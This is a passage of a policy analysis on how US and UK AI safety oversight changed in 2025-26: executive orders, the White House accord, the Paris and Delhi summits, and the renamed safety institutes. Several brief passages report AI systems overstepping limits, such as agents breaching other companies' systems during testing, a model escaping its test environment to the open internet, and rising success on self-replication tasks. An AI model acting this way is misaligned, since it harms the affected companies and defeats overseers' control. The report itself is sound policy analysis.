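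In one respect the new process is more thorough than the old duty, because Order 14409 lets officials examine a model themselves, whereas Order 14110 gave them a company's account of its own tests. Officials with secret knowledge of cyberattacks may find a dangerous ability that the company missed. The new threshold also depends on what a model can do, which is closer to the capability milestones that Bengio and colleagues recommended than a count of operations was. However, a developer whose model reaches the threshold is only invited to take part.

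The new process is much narrower because its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to deceive its operators, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking. Access also comes late, at most 30 days before the model is released to trusted partners, and by then the developer may have been using it internally for months. The 2023 order required companies to report planned training too.

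The change of agency probably explains part of this narrowing. The Secretary of Commerce ran the 2023 reporting scheme, whereas the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead under the 2026 order, and Commerce has only a consulting role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies implement the new order.

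There is a reasonable case for the voluntary approach. BGR calls it a "workable starting point," and companies that want the government's help with cyber defence have reason to take part. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the new framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If every leading developer cooperates, the government may learn more about cyber risks than it did from the old reports. The arrangement is weakest when a developer has an alarming model and a strong commercial reason to release it quickly.

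### A framework that the public cannot read

Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that an official confirmed this on 3 August without giving details. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with the industry. Three people familiar with the discussions told the news site Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

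Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had earlier shared a draft and received edits from the industry, but did not let people scan or photograph the final version, so even the companies that attended the meeting had to work largely from memory. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the meeting might have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they had not seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly choosing who gets a head start. This is plausible because the framework also covers the choice of partners who receive powerful models early.

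Some of the secrecy makes sense. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worried officials most. But the order describes only the benchmark as classified, not the framework for how companies and the government work together. Officials could presumably publish how long reviews last, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result without revealing the test questions.

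The secrecy also makes the replacement hard to judge. Anyone could read in Order 14110 which models it covered and what companies had to report, even though the reports were not public. Nobody outside the process can check whether the government asks companies for more or less under the 2026 framework than the three-page order behind it suggests.

One known omission from the final version, according to Axios, is a process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. The issue became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their cyber abilities, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan noted in August that Meta had become the third large developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company during safety testing.

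Order 14110 would not have closed this gap, because its reporting section did not require companies to report accidents, publicly or otherwise. Officials would at least have known which large models companies were training and could have asked about them. They might then have learned of an incident sooner, but only if the company chose to describe it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should assess both the monitoring and the internal checks, and a committee of the board should read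 the auditor's findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers more than the June order does. It includes biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and the danger that a model might hack into or use systems in ways its developer did not intend, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. The accord also applies from training onwards, and outside auditing is one of the measures Bengio and colleagues asked for.

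Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force. According to Mondaq, it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of supervision. It does not say who the auditors will be or what they must test, and it does not require anyone to send the results to the government. A company could hire a firm to review paperwork and still claim to have complied, which falls well short of the deep access that the scientists wanted for auditors.

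The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. If a model caused serious harm, a claimant might argue that its developer had skipped an audit that the leading companies had all endorsed. That would give the accord some force through liability law, but only after the harm, and only if a court accepted the argument.

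The table compares the two schemes of 2026 with the duty that ended in January 2025.

| | Reporting duty, Order 14110 | Framework, Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which models? | Those above the computing thresholds | Those above a secret cyber threshold | Frontier models of six signatories |
| At what stage? | From planning onwards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Training and deployment |
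| Which risks? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence on events, self-replication | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended access to systems |
| What does the government receive? | Written reports | Access to the model | Nothing specified |
| Are the terms public? | Yes | Only the outline in the order | Yes |

Together, the new schemes restore part of what the reports covered and add testing by government experts and a promise of outside audits. They do not restore the government's power to make companies comply. They also give officials no complete list of large training runs or of the clusters where companies could carry them out, and officials can ask for a model only if they know it exists.

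On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Arnold & Porter explain that the order changes no statute and places no duty on companies, so for now it changes only the name. But it also calls for a draft legal definition of the new term by late November 2026. If Congress adopted a definition narrower than the current one, existing AI laws could cover fewer systems.

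On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the group must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

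Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, when the accord was two months old, and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies said they would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each board committee will "aim" to meet about compliance by the same day.

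## The Paris summit and the change of agenda

Three weeks after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France and India co-hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third intergovernmental AI summit, after Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The first two had dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier models, but the Paris organisers gave most of the programme to investment, jobs, energy and wider access to AI. The American and British governments declined to sign the closing statement. The change of agenda mattered more than their refusal, which dominated the news but had no legal effect because the statement was not binding. In Seoul, governments and companies had agreed to prepare specific work on severe risks in time for Paris, and the organisers gave that work very little of the programme.

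### What Paris was meant to continue

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They wrote that frontier models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether people deliberately misuse the models or fail to control them. They promised to keep cooperating on these dangers, including at future safety summits. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, Torchio (2025) counts a planned scientific report on frontier AI among Bletchley's main results.

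In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. A threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before governments regarded it as severely dangerous without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples. One is a model that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Governments were to work out proposals with companies and researchers and discuss them before the French summit. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

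Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France," according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. In its framework, the company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it would check whether a model was getting close to them, and say what it would do if one was. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. These commitments are close to the if-then commitments that Bengio and colleagues had asked for, but companies would set their own thresholds and nobody could enforce the commitments. The update note to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,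 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

The scientists had presented an interim version of their report in Seoul, and governments expected the next edition in time for Paris.

### The Paris statement and the Bletchley Declaration

The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains the word "risk" once, where the signatories promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity." The longer Bletchley Declaration contains the word and its compounds 18 times. The table compares what governments wrote in each text on subjects related to risk.

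| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Possible, deliberately or by accident | Not mentioned |
| Misuse | A special concern in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | A source of "substantial risks" | Not mentioned |
| Disinformation | A risk that frontier models may amplify | The one risk that signatories promise to address |
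| Developers of frontier models | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | Signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| Research | An international network for research on frontier safety | A planned UN scientific panel on AI |
| Practical steps | National policies based on risk, and tools for safety testing | A platform for public-interest AI, and observatories for jobs and energy use |
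| Later meetings | More AI safety summits | Four events on AI in general |

Signatories of the Paris statement want AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy," and they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation. They arguably had no need to repeat the general warnings governments had issued in 2023, which nobody withdrew. The shared thresholds were unfinished, however. Governments had only agreed to develop them, and Paris was the deadline for discussing proposals. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no new date for them, an omission that rolled back a promise to develop thresholds rather than an existing rule.

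The signatories did not mention the International AI Safety Report either, though it had come out shortly before they met.

### Who signed, and what the refusal meant

Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. They included China, India and 20 other countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The six Bletchley countries missing from the list are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

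The document that the US and UK declined to sign in Paris was officially titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet." It was not a safety agreement, although the title of Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) could suggest that it was. It placed no legal duty on the governments that signed it, although people sometimes call it a treaty. Governments that declined to sign did not give up anything they had adopted before. The British government's page for the Bletchley Declaration, which officials updated two days after Paris, still lists both countries.

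The American government gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. Torchio writes that its delegation objected to references to existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future), to AI's environmental impact and to a role for the United Nations. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, adds that the Americans reportedly disliked the language on inclusivity and diversity. The final text leaves out existential risk but keeps the environment and the UN, so the Americans may have won one concession and refused to sign over the rest. It is also possible that they had little to remove. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that a leaked draft was already circulating on the first morning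 and that it barely alluded to Bletchley's aims. (RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the piece as his own view.)

Vance was much more open about the administration's attitude. He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025), and said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He made four points: that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries; that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off; that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and that the administration would pursue growth that created jobs for workers. He also argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit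 the companies already leading the field.

That line is about priorities, but Vance spent much of the speech on other complaints. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and its data protection law, which he said burdened small firms with legal costs. Neither law regulates the development of frontier models. A government could agree with him on both and still want companies to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, but Vance treated safety and overregulation as much the same problem.

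The British government gave almost the opposite explanation. A spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. In July 2025, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated both reasons in nearly the same words when writing to a member of the House of Lords. She added that the government had agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

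The objection about national security has some basis, since the Paris text omits the concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology that governments had raised at Bletchley. But a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits." If that note is accurate, Britain had accepted the same limit when it hosted the Bletchley summit. The objection about governance is harder to understand, because the Bletchley Declaration was hardly more precise about who should govern AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

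People in Britain and elsewhere disagreed about what Britain's refusal meant. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought it could damage the country's credibility on safe AI. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed it, partly in the hope of continuing to work closely with American partners. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggested in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that Britain might be defending the Bletchley approach against a weak text. Their interpretation was reasonable at the time, but three days after the summit the government removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

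### What happened to the report and the company frameworks

The International AI Safety Report was the first full edition of the study that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Bengio led it, and about a hundred experts took part. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers might reduce them, but makes no policy recommendations. The scientists had met their deadline, but the organisers gave the report little prominence. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that it was discussed in a back room, and that a speaker in the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Campos and Touzet describe banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction." They find this odd at a summit that, in their view, had sidelined the scientists.

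Many of the companies had also published their frameworks by then, according to Caroli, but none presented one at the summit. Companies and safety groups held sessions on them in hotels around Paris instead, as Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls. This weakened the commitments because publicity was their only enforcement. A session where ministers compared sixteen frameworks side by side would have embarrassed any company with a thin one or none. Outsiders could still scrutinize the companies, but governments had passed up their best opportunity to do so.

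Investment got the attention at the summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. European companies and investors pledged another €150 billion, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised €50 billion through a new programme called InvestAI. Torchio gives the public share as €58 billion, probably because that figure also includes the EU's "AI factories", as it does in Campos and Touzet. These are all promises, and most of the money would have to come from private firms.

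### Was the wider agenda a mistake?

The organisers had a serious case for changing the agenda. Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, while more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to CSIS. Most of those countries have no frontier AI developer, and their governments are more likely to worry about whether their citizens can use AI at all, what it will do to jobs and who will supply the electricity. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, founded a platform to support open data, models and technical help for public purposes. Paris was also the first of these summits where governments discussed AI's energy use.

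The French and Indian co-chairs of the summit's working group on governance had prepared for this breadth. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Singh and Verdier) describes seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and says the group took a "broad lens" that covered technical standards, public policies and safety frameworks. Macron did not reject regulation. He told the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that he argued in his closing speech that people would reject AI they could not trust. Torchio criticises the outcome but calls Macron's ambition to widen the agenda commendable.

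This defence is weakened by the fact that other bodies already covered most of the added subjects. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions the UN, the OECD and the G20, and argues that Bletchley was useful because it dealt with extreme risks that those bodies did not. Public-interest AI may have been neglected at the earlier summits, but almost no other forum dealt with extreme risk. The Paris statement could also have covered the wider agenda and still mentioned extreme risk. Twenty-two of the countries that signed it had accepted a warning about catastrophic harm fifteen months earlier, so a paragraph repeating that warning would have asked nothing new of them. Caroli points out that agreement is harder to reach among a hundred countries than among thirty, and the Americans reportedly objected to any mention of existential risk. These reasons explain the omission better than the merits of a wider agenda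 do.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity," according to CSIS, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme AI risk, urged countries not to sign such a vague statement. Bengio spent the week at side events, discussing the risks of the most powerful models. Most of these people had wanted the summit series to stay focused on safety, so their disappointment is unsurprising, but the documents support their main point. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that the summit also gave little time to harms AI was already causing, so anyone who hoped these would replace speculative harms on the agenda had reason to be disappointed too.

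The critics disagreed about what to do next. Campos and Touzet relayed a proposal to split later summits into two tracks, one for frontier risks and one for AI in the public interest. They suggested creating a new forum if that failed, citing the 1955 Geneva conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared knowledge about civilian nuclear power and helped start cooperation on nuclear safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought steering the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because combining so many subjects would produce weak texts on all of them. He wanted separate channels for safety and security, run by technical experts and narrow enough for the Americans to accept.

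### Delhi, February 2026

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) reported that the Indian government released a declaration on 21 February with the support of 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). This time the United States and the United Kingdom took part, alongside China, Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia.

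Governments had now dropped even the vocabulary of the earlier summits. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the full text that NewsX (2026) printed. The common position had moved from Bletchley, where governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent, to Delhi, where they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important." The rest of the passage on secure AI endorses "industry-led voluntary measures," technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. It also welcomes the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

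Most of the declaration concerns access to computing resources, skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the summit had secured more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two new voluntary pledges by frontier developers, one of which concerns data on how people use AI.

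American support for the Delhi declaration is fairly easy to explain, because the text omits existential risk and the UN, stresses national sovereignty and describes nearly every initiative in it as voluntary. British support is more puzzling. The declaration is no clearer about global governance than the Paris statement was, and it mentions security only in general terms, so both British objections to the Paris statement seem to apply to it too. Ministers may have relaxed their standards, or they may have had other reasons for refusing in 2025 that they did not give. The obvious difference is that the US signed the Delhi declaration, which fits the suspicion that Britain followed the US in Paris but falls well short of proving it.

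The number of signatories is a poor measure of progress on extreme risk. The Paris and Delhi texts each drew far more signatures than the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but committed governments to less on the dangers that had prompted the summits.

### What continued outside the summits

The International AI Safety Report continued after the change of agenda. A second edition came out in February 2026, the month of the Delhi summit, though the Delhi declaration does not mention it. Governments in Seoul had promised to support future editions, and that promise has held in the narrow sense that scientists still produce the report. The report is less closely tied to decisions than its founders intended, because heads of government no longer meet to discuss the dangers it describes.

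The safety institutes also kept working together. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate their research on AI safety. Six months later, in San Francisco, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They said they wanted to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety," according to *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED). The United States chaired the network at first.

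In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten members stayed, including the United States. Several, including Canada and Singapore, still have "safety" in their institutes' names.

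The network kept up its pace after the change. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as advice for outside organisations that test models. The guidance explains how to choose a benchmark, make results from different testers comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. The advice on drawing out abilities addresses Bengio and colleagues' worry that tests can miss dangerous abilities. The Canadian institute added a paper on what testers should publish, which recommends openness in general but secrecy for details that could help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test.

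The new name reflects a narrower purpose. The network's founders spoke of advancing safety, whereas its members now describe their task as measuring what advanced AI can do. Good measurement is necessary for almost any safety rule, and a technical body may do it better without political arguments about the word "safety." The network is also now close to the separate, expert-led channel that Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended. But showing that a model gives real help with a biological weapon doesn't determine how much help is too much or what the developer should then do. Ministers agreed in Seoul to work this out together, but neither the network's guidance nor the Delhi declaration addresses it.

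## The renaming of the US and UK institutes

Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both kept testing models. The British institute dropped bias from its priorities but otherwise does much the same work. CAISI gained access to more companies' unreleased models, but in 2026 it lost two directors in about three months and stopped publishing its evaluations. Most of the harm to CAISI therefore came about a year after the renaming that had worried people.

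### The institutes in January 2025

The British institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one was part of NIST, inside the Commerce Department. Neither had a statute of its own, so a minister could change its name, priorities or leadership without asking the legislature. Both therefore had little legal independence from the start, which is relevant to the charge that they later lost their independence.

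The institutes could still do useful work with the companies' consent. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They then published their findings on the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development.

The British institute had much more money. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million in initial funding, while the American one had about $10 million a year.

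The UK institute's remit was also broad, and the government's founding plan of November 2023 covered misuse, the security of AI systems, loss of control and effects on society, including biased outputs and discrimination. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that its vision centred on reducing the risks of models. She also stressed watermarking, which helps people tell AI-generated content from real content.

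### What Britain kept and what it dropped

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The new name was meant to reflect serious risks with security implications. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives as examples using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Weapons and cyberattacks were already among the institute's main subjects. To address the crimes, Kyle added a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

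The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were not consistent about whether this was a change. Kyle promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change," and ten days later he said in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. The word "always" does not fit the founding plan, which promised tests for bias. However, the institute's best-known evaluations had tested for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, so the government was probably cutting a small part of the institute's work.

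On the same day as the written statement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, to explain where the work on bias would go. He cited his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems before and during use. Both may help people harmed by a biased hiring program. But these schemes support other people's solutions rather than having government scientists examine powerful models before release, so they only partly replace what the institute had planned.

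For extreme risk, the more important question was what would happen to research on loss of control, which the press release does not mention. All its examples are of people using AI to do harm, so a reader could have concluded that the institute would now study only misuse. Kyle corrected that impression in his letter, where he cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. In the statement to parliament, he added that the institute would be critical to work on these risks.

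He also told Onwurah that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so the institute can test it without the developer's permission, but only after its release. The instruction widened the institute's scope. Because a minister could set its programme this directly, another minister could use the same power to narrow it.

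In the press release about the institute, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services and help the economy grow. A different unit, Sovereign AI, had negotiated the deal, but a department that hopes to gain from a company's products may still be less willing to publish embarrassing test results about them. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the institute has no legal independence that would prevent it.

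### Britain's money and output since the change

The best recent figure for the British institute's budget is indirect. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the American centre's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million. This cannot be compared directly with the taskforce's start-up money of 2023, which was meant to last more than one year, but it makes it unlikely that Britain had given up on testing. The British institute said in 2025 that it employed more than 100 technical staff.

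The UK institute expanded its work on loss of control after the name change. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. That December it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Some of these tests used simplified versions of the steps models would need to take to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power. Models that copied themselves without approval would cross one of the Beijing red lines. The success rate on two sets of these tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

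In July 2026 the British and American bodies tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits (ways of using software flaws to break in) or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to Khanna (2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the finding in a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In August, security researchers reported that the same model had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. This happened during testing by a third party, not the governments, but it made the joint warning look well judged.

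The preliminary cyber assessment was narrower than the joint reports of 2024, which also covered biology. But it showed that, seventeen months after Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name, the two institutes could still examine an important foreign model together and report publicly on it.

Fraud and images of child abuse do serious harm, and the government has good reason to study how AI contributes to them, but they are not extreme risks in the sense used by Bengio and colleagues. If the criminal misuse team's new work takes scientists or money away from research on biological weapons or loss of control, the institute could lose some of its original purpose even if its official list of subjects stays the same. The Alignment Project suggests that this had not happened by the end of 2025. A published breakdown of spending by type of risk would show whether it had.

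### The bill that never came

The British institute still relies on companies' goodwill, although the Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the new Labour government's plans for legislation, the government promised only to look for appropriate legislation and did not name a bill.

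In November 2024, Kyle said that a law within the next year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from the government. These changes would have addressed the institute's main weaknesses by preventing companies from refusing tests and making it harder for ministers to interfere with the results.

Early in 2025 newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, because the government wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. On 7 September 2026 the government published an AI policy update that did not list a frontier bill. A week later, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee cannot make ministers introduce legislation, and the government has still not delivered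 the bill.

Britain never adopted the bill, so its absence is not a rollback under the definition used for the other cases. For extreme risk, that absence nevertheless matters more than the change of name, because companies can still decline to hand over a model. If Parliament had passed Kyle's proposals, people would have been better protected than they were in January 2025, even with the institute renamed.

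### How the American institute changed in 2025

Kelly left the American institute in February 2025, and the administration did not include the institute's staff in its delegation to the Paris summit. In March, Wired reported that NIST had changed the research agreement for the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and civil society organisations that contribute to its work. NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It now asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias," a goal it linked to human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

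These instructions applied to outside partners and did not require the institute's own scientists to stop testing for cyber or biological risks. But they showed partners what kind of research the government wanted. A university group considering research on discrimination by AI models or on loss of control would have noticed that neither subject fitted the new language very well.

Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security." He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards," but the institute had never set a legally binding standard for companies. In an opinion piece the next day, Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School called the language somewhat contradictory, because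 Lutnick promised both that the centre would uphold national security standards and that they would not limit innovators (Carvao, 2025). In his view, the administration was keeping its commitment to standards but moving the emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

Lutnick gave the centre six tasks:

- help develop guidelines and voluntary standards for secure AI
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security
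- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow how widely foreign systems are adopted
- look for weaknesses in adversaries' systems, such as hidden "backdoors" that let someone else take control
- work on testing methods with other agencies, including the defence and energy departments
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

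The first two tasks continued the institute's existing work. A week later, in *NIST Announcements*, Burkhardt (2025) told NIST's advisory committee that under the reform the centre was staying inside NIST and becoming the industry's primary government contact for testing. Biden's national security memorandum had already given the institute that role.

Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." All three are central to the scientists' worries about misuse. Loss of control is not on the list, and the word "demonstrable" could be read as excluding it. Experts can show fairly directly whether a model can find a software flaw, but it is much harder to show that a future model will resist its operators. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to prepare for that danger before anyone could demonstrate it in practice.

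The task of opposing foreign regulation was new, and it fits poorly with testing. A scientific body earns trust by reporting results regardless of whose interests they serve. If it also argues that a European safety rule unnecessarily burdens American companies, foreign officials may wonder whether its scientists would publish evidence in favour of that rule. American companies may like the arrangement, but it makes the centre's measurements less useful to other governments.

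The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, published within two months of Lutnick's statement, brought back some of the missing subjects. Under the plan, CAISI was to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to keep its tests up to date with help from the security agencies. It was also to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a programme to understand how models work internally, make them resistant to attack and keep them under control. The plan did not give CAISI any power over companies.

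The plan also gave CAISI the political task of studying Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and told it to publish evaluations "as appropriate." In September 2025 the centre published a long comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, covering performance, security, censorship and agreement with party talking points. The security work is relevant to safety. Whether a chatbot repeats a government's account of history matters to its users but has little to do with extreme risk.

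### More companies agree to testing

On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta, another large American developer, had no such agreement.

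The new agreements let government scientists test models both before and after public release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. This makes the tests considerably better, because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to, and testers who see only refusals can't measure that ability. Someone who steals the weights or gets around the safeguards could then use it. This access is still shallower than what Bengio and colleagues wanted for auditors, but it is closer to that than testing only the product customers use.

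By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is a large number for a body with $10 million a year, and it shows that the United States kept testing after it changed the name. But the number is a poor measure of depth, since a week of cyber tests and a months-long study of biological risks would each count as one evaluation. CAISI has published only some of the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how many covered unreleased models or found something alarming.

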